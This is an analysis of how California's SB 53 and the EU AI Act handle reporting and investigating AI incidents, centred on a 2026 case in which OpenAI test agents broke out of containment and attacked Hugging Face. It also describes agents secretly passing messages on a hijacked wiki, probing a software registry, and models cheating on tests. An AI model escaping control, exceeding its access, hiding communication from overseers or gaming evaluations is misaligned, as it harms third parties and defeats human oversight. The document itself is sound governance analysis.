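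Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking ability increases the damage an AI agent could do, but so do most other improvements in capability, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

However, SB 53 requires the incident to demonstrate an increased risk, not to cause the harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control. This makes it harder to argue that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk, although the statute sets no baseline for measuring the increase.

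The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than Cal OES's brief statement suggests. But the developer decides first, and it could argue in good faith that it has no such duty. Anthropic could more easily argue this about its own four incidents, because it found no attempt at concealment in any of them.

Even the deadline would be open to dispute, because it depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If that was on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the 15 days ended on 4 August. If discovery includes what an internal team saw in late May, the deadline passed in the first half of June, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

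### Whether EU law required a report

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Experts disagree about whether it was required to.

Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the Act because the main model was unreleased and the test was internal. Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before release. DIGITAL SME, which represents small European technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. The dates support this reply. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol widely available on 9 July (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*), and the break-in at Hugging Face began a day or two later.

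*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that OpenAI had to report the breach, but warns that future incidents may not qualify. The case for reporting a similar attack would be much weaker if only unreleased models had carried it out.

The breach must also count as a serious incident. It caused no injury, and there is no sign that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The agents took private data, which could infringe data protection rights, but OpenAI describes the amount as limited. The breach would therefore probably fail a test of large-scale interference like the one in the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems. It is more likely to qualify as serious harm to property, but only if compromised servers and stolen credentials count as damaged property.

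The breach is a borderline case under the Act's definition alone, but it fits the Code much better, because the Code gives a cyberattack as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI is a full signatory to the Code. Since it connected its models to the attack on 20 July, its initial report would have been due by 25 July. The reporting duty already applied by then, although the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August.

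OpenAI's handling of less damaging incidents shows how much reporting duties depend on the meaning of "serious". In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies.

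It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. According to The Next Web, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Euractiv's article appears to be later, but The Next Web's account relies on a named official.

In a third case, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The AI Office has since put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic,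 according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Reporting before harm occurs

Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize such reports for arriving too late. If a developer has to report only incidents that kill people or cause enormous damage, the government will mostly have heard about them from the news already. It is also odd to make reporting depend on deception or increased catastrophic risk, because officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether either was present.

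A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is correct, because SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, and the state would learn nothing about what a frontier model might do from a report of a stolen employee password.

Making the category too broad would also have drawbacks. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every instance of misbehaviour would give a small office more reports than it could handle. It might also discourage testing, since a company that looks less closely at its models finds less to report.

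But the reply doesn't address what was unusual about this case. OpenAI's models attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and no human had told them to. A law could easily separate this from ordinary security breaches at AI companies, for example by covering any case in which a model gains access to outside systems that its developer meant to keep it out of. This rule would have included the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and excluded nearly everything Cal OES seems worried about.

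The legislature's stated aims also support the critics. According to SB 53's findings, reporting should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A risk that has already killed someone is no longer emerging. The original loss-of-control category, which lawmakers later narrowed to incidents causing death or injury, would have served this aim better and would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered it too.

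The reporting threshold should also be low because, in a graduated system, lighter obligations should require less evidence. A four-item report is about the lightest obligation a government can place on a company with more than $500 million in revenue, yet SB 53 requires strong evidence of danger before a company must file one. The EU's definition has a similar weakness, though its reports are more demanding and can lead to further action.

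Arnold and Llerena propose requiring more detailed reports for more severe incidents. Light reports could cover any event that reveals unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities or failures of safety and security. Incidents that fall into the narrow categories in today's laws could require more detailed disclosures. In urgent cases, a company might send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem. Less serious events could go into periodic reports, perhaps in aggregated form. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to have the power to adjust the categories, because some events will stop being informative once experts understand them.

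It is hard to say how much an earlier report would have helped. If California had required a report of unauthorised internet access within 15 days, OpenAI would have had to report its late-May observations to Cal OES about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, but preparing the report might have alerted senior staff to the problem. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. However, the team that noticed the activity in May might not have realised that it was reportable.

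This last problem affects any system that relies on self-reporting, however broad its categories. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the activity on the German wiki and RubyGems. OpenAI set limits even on the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

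State officials know even less about incidents that companies don't report. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Cal OES can't demand the records that would show whether companies are complying.

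## Models that have not been released

OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers are usually the first to use their own models, sometimes for a long time. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Arnold and Llerena expect internal models to be more capable than public ones most of the time, and to run with fewer safeguards in some tests. They also think the gap may widen as developers use AI to speed up their research.

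A law that applies only once a model is released does not cover the months when only the developer has access to its strongest model. Experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies before release. SB 53 clearly does, but it requires little more than a summary.

### The EU's research and testing exemptions

Two paragraphs of Article 2 limit the Act's scope. In the original 2024 wording, which Pistillo quotes, the Act does not apply to:

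- AI systems or models, and whatever they produce, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built them and put them into service (Article 2(6))
- "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service (Article 2(8))

Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, which can include the provider's own use.

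Article 2(6) is probably the narrower exemption because of the word "sole". Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even if someone uses them for research (AI Act Explorer). The recital also treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research, but the Act defines neither.

Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Scientific research under REACH takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but a model that a company uses to make its training runs more efficient would not. The analogy has limits because some science is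 enormous, such as the work at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and because "scientific research" in EU data protection law has a broad meaning that includes privately funded work.

Article 2(8) matters more for safety tests because it exempts testing regardless of purpose, except testing in real-world conditions. "Real-world conditions" refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, so the term poorly describes a model escaping from a simulated environment.

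### The argument that internal tests are out of reach

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the exemption at face value. The Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", he said in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article by the legal commentator Zhang Ying, derives a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions and regards it as a structural loophole. With the details that Pistillo adds, the argument runs as follows:

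1. The duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.
2. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market.
3. The Act applies to a company as a provider of such a model only if the company places it on the market. For AI systems, putting them into service is enough, but Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention this for models.
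4. A company that only tests a model internally has not placed it on the market.
5. The company therefore has no Article 55 duties for that model, and Article 2(8) exempts the test in any case.

The definitions support most of these steps. Pistillo mainly challenges the assumption that a model which stays inside a company can't be on the market. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Developers usually give a model tools, permissions and an interface before using it for serious work, and these turn it into a system. On this view, the Act already covers many models that only a company's staff can use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that an internal model is out of scope.

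There are two difficulties with this. First, Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect anyone's rights. A developer could dispute what counts as essential, particularly if it uses one model to help train another. Second, a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so Recital 97 may not prevail over the plain wording of Article 2(1)(a).

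Even if Pistillo is right, much of the argument for exemption still holds. Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before any deployment, internal or external. The Act might therefore cover a company whose engineers use a model every day but not one still testing the same model before letting staff use it. It is unclear where testing ends and internal use begins.

### The life-cycle argument

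The European Commission reasons from the duties instead of the definitions. The duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers risks from a model's development. If this duty began only at release, a provider could assess those risks only after they had passed.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes the provider's later development work. The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

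The Code of Practice follows the same approach. Pistillo notes that its signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life cycle, including before release, and to continuing development only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. They must also describe how they have used the model to develop or oversee other models. Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model it hasn't finished training. This offers some further support, because the Act's drafters evidently didn't think every duty had to wait for a release.

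This argument may be compatible with Article 2(8), because the exemption could protect the test while leaving the provider responsible for failing to assess the risks that the test created. The Commission may be considering a similar reading. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

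But the life cycle only determines when a provider's duties begin, and Pistillo treats which models they apply to as a separate question. If a company intends to release a model, it makes good sense to require risk assessment during development, and the life-cycle argument is fairly strong. If the company never releases the model, there may be no covered model whose life cycle could begin. The Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover, but the Commission can hold signatories to their commitments. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their commitments under the Code.

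A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower interpretation in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test and then affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

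The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but the legal basis is weak. Under the Act, a model is on the market only after someone supplies it, which doesn't happen when a model escapes. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. Article 2(1)(c) covers some foreign providers when people in the EU use an AI system's output, but it applies to systems rather than models. The official's position is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement to Soares a month earlier, since duties that begin with pre-training should apply whether or not a model escapes.

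Other experts fall between these positions. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the Commission has the legal powers it needs, but he described a power to restrict or recall models already on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on models still in testing. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He also compares the situation to EU product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the provider did to stop the model from leaving its control.

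### A test with a released and an unreleased model

The Hugging Face case involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased one, OpenAI's internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol had become widely available on 9 July, just before the break-in. The table applies each argument to both models.

| Model | If duties begin at release | If duties cover the whole life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | Not covered | Covered |
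| GPT-5.6 Sol, after release | Covered | Covered |
| Internal research model | Not covered, unless it is a version of a released model | Covered if it is a version of a released model; otherwise disputed |

The two arguments therefore lead to the same conclusion about Sol during the break-in. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test, but that version probably doesn't count as a separate, unreleased model, because the Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. The arguments lead to different conclusions about 8 July, when agents regained internet access. If OpenAI had already supplied Sol to some customers in the EU by then, the release date would be earlier and the conclusions would be the same for that day too.

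The same rule about versions could also cover the research model. If OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as a product on the EU market, the Commission could treat it as part of that product's life cycle. If it came from a separate run, the Commission would have to rely on OpenAI's internal use of the model or on the effects of its escape. Determining which case applies would require technical records that OpenAI holds.

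OpenAI might also invoke Article 2(6), since it describes the model as a research model. But it would have to show that it developed and used the model solely for scientific research, and measuring how well models can hack also helps a company decide what to release and with which safeguards. The conditions weren't well controlled either.

The Commission may be able to investigate the intrusion through Sol's smaller part in it. Agents running on both models took part in the same evaluation, so an inquiry into whether OpenAI properly assessed the risk of testing Sol could cover many of the same containment failures. The Commission could not do this if a developer used only models it never released. The exemption may therefore give developers a reason to keep released models out of their most dangerous tests, even though unreleased models are often more capable.

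### California's summaries of internal use

SB 53 avoids much of this dispute by explicitly covering internal use. A large frontier developer's frontier AI framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Section 22757.12(d), which Cal OES reproduces on its reporting page, also requires the developer to send the agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives to Cal OES in writing. The agency doesn't have to agree to that schedule.

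An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to the California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed them from the disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. SB 53 exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets the agency pass incident reports to other parts of government does not mention the summaries. The law does not tell Cal OES to respond to the summaries, and the agency cannot demand the full assessment behind a summary.

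Arnold and Llerena find such limits on sharing confusing. A summary might describe a surprising advance in automated AI research, or deceptive behaviour that falls short of a reportable incident. They think the federal government will often be the main actor on national security and loss of control, yet this information may stay with a state agency that has little authority to use it. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank about unreleased models, but restricted sharing with a federal body could preserve most of that benefit.

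No summary is publicly known to exist. Cal OES's page has a portal for submitting summaries but gives no figures on filings. A developer on a three-month schedule that began in January 2026 would have sent about three by early October. Because the system is confidential, little can be inferred from the lack of public evidence about whether companies have complied.

Timely summaries could be useful. Cal OES might have learned from one covering April to June what an OpenAI team had noticed in late May, but only if OpenAI had included those observations in an assessment of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also have argued that training and testing a model are not "internal use", which SB 53 doesn't define.

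### The incentive to assess less

Under a duty to summarise any assessment, a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, companies have an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. A careful company would give the state more evidence of danger than a careless one, and could attract more scrutiny as a result.

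SB 53 partly limits this incentive. A large frontier developer must follow its published framework, so it can't simply drop an assessment it has promised to make. However, it writes the framework itself, so a developer that wants to assess less could promise only brief or infrequent assessments of internal use. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the developer can also change the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

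As a remedy, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments. They don't specify these in detail, but a law could, for instance, require an assessment before a new model's first wide internal use, list the risks it must cover, and require a report even if the developer found nothing. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for uncovering a problem. They cite evaluation organisations such as METR in support of periodic reporting, which reduces the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

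Even with minimum requirements, someone would still have to check the quality of the work, since a developer could cover every listed risk superficially. Illinois has gone further than California. According to Huxiu, its law lists development among the activities that trigger regulation and relies partly on annual third-party audits. An auditor could notice that a developer had stopped running a difficult test, which Cal OES could not learn from a summary alone.

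The EU AI Act has less of this problem for models it clearly covers, because Article 55 requires the assessment itself. A provider that skips it has breached the Act, even if it has nothing to report. California could adopt the same principle without copying the EU's other powers, but the legislature would have to act, since SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES set minimum standards for developers' assessments.

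## Requesting information and evaluating a model in the EU

The Commission can go beyond what developers report about themselves by asking its own questions and, if the answers aren't good enough, testing the model. It has sent several rounds of questions since August 2026 but doesn't appear to have tested a model yet.

The table lists the steps from informal talks to an evaluation. The AI Office doesn't have to go through all of them. The only required order is that the Office must request information and find it insufficient before it evaluates a model to check compliance.

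| Step | Trigger | Who decides | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Any question about how a provider complies | AI Office | Nothing; the talks are voluntary |
| Structured dialogue | A planned request for information, access or measures | AI Office | Nothing, though a formal request may follow |
| Information request (Article 91) | A need for information to assess compliance, or a substantiated request from the scientific panel | Commission | Give correct and complete answers by the deadline |
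| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the most capable class | Scientific panel; the Commission then decides whether to act | Nothing until the Commission acts |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Give the access that the Commission specifies |

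### Informal talks and structured dialogue

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the Act doesn't mention. Providers can decline them, but few are likely to, because the Office can use its formal powers instead.

The Act allows the Office to open a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or a specific measure. Before an access request, the Office uses the dialogue to learn more about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures for reducing risk (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The dialogue is optional for the Office, so a provider can't refuse to answer a request because no dialogue took place. The Act sets no time limit for the talks, which might help a provider that wants to stall, but the Office can end them at any point by sending the request.

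In talks, engineers can explain a test directly and officials can ask follow-up questions on the spot. But the Act's fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a company takes less legal risk by leaving an awkward test result out of a meeting than out of a written reply. Outsiders also can't see what the AI Office asked or which answers it accepted.

### Information requests

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a provider already has to draw up, including records of testing and risk assessment for the most capable models. It can also request anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 91* does not require the Commission to suspect a breach first.

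A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission sets the deadline case by case. The provider remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026), the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, after which the company risks a fine. The Commission may plan to proceed this way, but Article 91 does not require a second request. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request is "finable on its own".

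Answering questions is a fairly light burden for a large developer, and the Commission has nothing to reverse afterwards. The power is correspondingly limited and applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission can't use it to question a cloud company that rented out the chips or an organisation whose servers a model broke into, unless that organisation also provides such a model. Article 91 also doesn't let the Commission enter premises or order a company to preserve its records.

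### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the most capable class. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission can then choose to use its investigative powers, after informing the AI Board.

An alert puts independent experts' concerns on record, which makes them harder for the Commission to ignore. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They have no direct access to companies' records, but they can ask the Commission to request information they need for their work. They must substantiate the request and show that the information is necessary and proportionate.

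Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its powers began. But the panel's members were not in place until 1 June 2026, the date of the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), when only two months of that year remained.

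The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. It has since contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026). The same account mentions no qualified alert. An alert would add little while the Office is already investigating the incidents that worry the panel, but would be more useful for a model the Office had overlooked or decided to leave alone.

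### Evaluating a model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the provider's answers to an information request are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it does not suspect a breach and the provider has been entirely open about the model.

The Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March. The Office would presumably have to consult the Board's members in writing to start an evaluation over the winter.

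Article 92 itself is vague about access. It mentions application programming interfaces, or APIs, through which software sends a model questions and receives its answers, as well as other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider might have argued that the API its customers use was enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes that argument much harder. It has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2 of the regulation, the access may include:

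- the model's weights
- its source code
- the infrastructure that hosts it
- the means to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction
- every level of access that the provider gives its own staff, and possibly more

An evaluator using an ordinary API mostly learns how a model behaves with its safeguards on. An evaluator who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measure what it can do. With access to the hosting infrastructure, an evaluator could answer questions like those raised by the summer's incidents, such as how an agent might get from a test environment to the open internet.

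The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. It may also set minimum technical requirements, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for the tests. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The main protection for providers is that the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. For example, the Office wouldn't need the weights to find out whether a model's public version answers questions about weapons. Security is another reason to limit access, because each additional copy of the weights could be stolen. Evaluating the model on the provider's own infrastructure would often be safer than moving it to Brussels.

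The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train its model to do well on them. But without logs it is harder to settle a dispute about what the model did, or to trace an evaluator who misused the access. The Office would therefore need to keep good records of its own.

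#### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and Articles 3 and 4 of the implementing regulation govern the appointment. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through a procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the fastest option.

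When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier Commission appointments and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect the information they receive.

The contract rule is sensible but may be awkward in practice. An evaluator usually needs a developer's cooperation to gain experience with its unreleased or unsafeguarded models, and that often involves a contract. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The regulation requires the Commission to consider contracts but doesn't treat every contract as disqualifying, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up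 for experience.

Providers can object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This high standard should prevent companies from delaying an evaluation with a series of weak objections.

### Systems built on a provider's own model

The AI Office has separate powers to investigate the AI systems that it alone supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, those systems also include ones from another company in the developer's group. The exceptions include AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and AI in products such as medical devices.

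The powers come from a new provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. The Office can:

- request information informally, in which case the company may decline but may not give misleading answers, or demand it by formal decision
- carry out remote or on-site inspections, copy records, question staff and seal premises
- order a company to provide access to a system and explain it
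- order a company to retain data and documents
- appoint outside experts and auditors

The Office can use these powers before it opens an investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't review whether it is necessary. A company can challenge the Office's decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft with those in EU competition law.

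Oddly, officials can enter a developer's European office to investigate its chatbot, but the Act gives them no equivalent power to investigate the model inside it. They can also order the developer to keep records about the system, but not about the model as such.

The Office might be able to close part of the gap by investigating both the AI system and its model. Under Article 75a, it may use what it collects only for the purpose of the Act, which also contains the duties for models. But officials have to state the subject and purpose of an inspection, so a company would probably object if they arrived to investigate a chatbot and left with evidence about a training run. On-site inspections also cover only premises in the EU, and American developers are likely to keep many of the most relevant staff and records elsewhere.

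National authorities can also prompt the Office to act. If one of them suspects that a system under the Office's supervision breaks the rules, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the Office must, within 30 days, supply any information it considers relevant.

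### The requests of 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask for access to a model. This could be slow, as it was with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had proactively offered access to its own technology, but that talks with Anthropic had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access, KFGO reported. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after the EU had sought access for months, according to The Next Web.

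Even then, the offer was not the same as an evaluation by the AI Office. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic made it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the time that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the Office had its full powers.

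Reports on the formal requests that followed seem to conflict over dates and recipients, mostly because they describe different requests. The Commission sent the earliest ones in the last week of August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, put the number of recipients at more than 30, in the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen's account to Euractiv shows that this figure combines two groups:

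- **Copyright.** More than 30 companies received questions on how they comply with EU copyright rules. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.
- **Security.** Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, by humans or by AI. The Commission also asked about outside evaluators' access, the response to outside safety recommendations and the monitoring of models after release.

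Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in very close dialogue with them. The copyright requests follow the enforcement pyramid quite closely, since companies that ignored an informal question received a formal one. The choice of recipients for the security questions is harder to judge. Close dialogue may have given the AI Office everything it needed, but it leaves less of a written record to consult if a provider's assurances later prove false.

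On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's attacks. Five days later, according to Constantin's summary, Euronews reported that both companies had volunteered documents and that the Office had judged them insufficient. Constantin calls this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Article 5 of the implementing regulation allows it to use its investigative powers before opening proceedings.

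By 24 November, according to Uuk, the Commission had asked both companies for additional information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. These later requests most likely included the scientific panel's questions, because the October requests were already public on the day of the panel's special meeting. The Commission has not published when it sent any of these requests, so the press reports give only the latest possible dates.

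On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure | Days with powers in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face breach | 0 | None |
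| 2 August | The Commission's powers begin | 12 | 0 |
| 26 August | Press reports the first information requests | 36 | 24 |
| 9 October | Press reports the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | 80 | 68 |
| 24 November | Uuk reports the additional questions | 126 | 114 |
| 4 December | The Commission says it has only sent requests | 136 | 124 |

The Commission heard about the breach slightly before the public did. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about their incidents before disclosing them. OpenAI's early notice adds very little to the 136 days, because the company had connected its agents to Hugging Face only on 20 July.

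### What sets the pace

The Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is a rough standard. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, just under four months later, in December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine within a year, but argues that the cases made platforms take the law more seriously.

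By 4 December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers for just over four months without opening any proceedings. It was therefore slightly behind the DSA's pace, but would still be close if it opened a case in December. The Office had some advantages, including a year of talks with providers before its powers began and a prominent incident less than two weeks before they did. But the DSA team was larger and had learned from years of competition cases. Much of what it investigated was also visible to anyone with an account on the platform, whereas the public can't see how well an AI developer isolates its test environments.

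#### Capacity

According to Pisonero Hernández, over 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff worked in its safety unit in June, and most of those in the unit had technical backgrounds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported in July that 38 more people would begin monitoring companies. These are probably the posts that still depend on the 2027 budget, so they can't have made much difference in 2026.

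Forty people is a small staff to supervise every model in the most capable class, and the Digital Omnibus also gave the Office many AI systems to supervise. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

Still, a shortage of staff doesn't explain the record very well. The Office questioned more than 30 companies within 24 days of gaining its powers. Writing a few pages of questions for two companies it was already talking to would have taken far less work. Staffing is likely to matter more at the next step, because an evaluation with access to weights and infrastructure could occupy a good part of the safety unit for weeks.

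#### Evidence

Lack of evidence better explains the period since October. The documents the companies volunteered weren't enough, so the Office asked for more, and it was still reading the replies in December. The Act also encourages requesting information first, since the Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding that information insufficient.

But the Office didn't have to wait for complete answers about the July intrusion before starting an evaluation, though more evidence would have helped it decide what to test. It could have used Article 92 to investigate the systemic risk, and OpenAI's own public account gave it substantial grounds to do so for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the breach.

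#### Caution

The Office's caution seems to have mattered most, at least until October. The Office said in advance that it would prefer talks, sent no security requests to some providers that had talked to it, and accepted voluntary documents about the incidents before demanding more.

Some of this is good practice. The research exemption makes the Commission's powers over internal tests legally uncertain, and losing its first case could weaken its position in later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed officials early, which a regulator should encourage. Fear of American retaliation may also have contributed, although there is no direct evidence that it delayed any of the requests.

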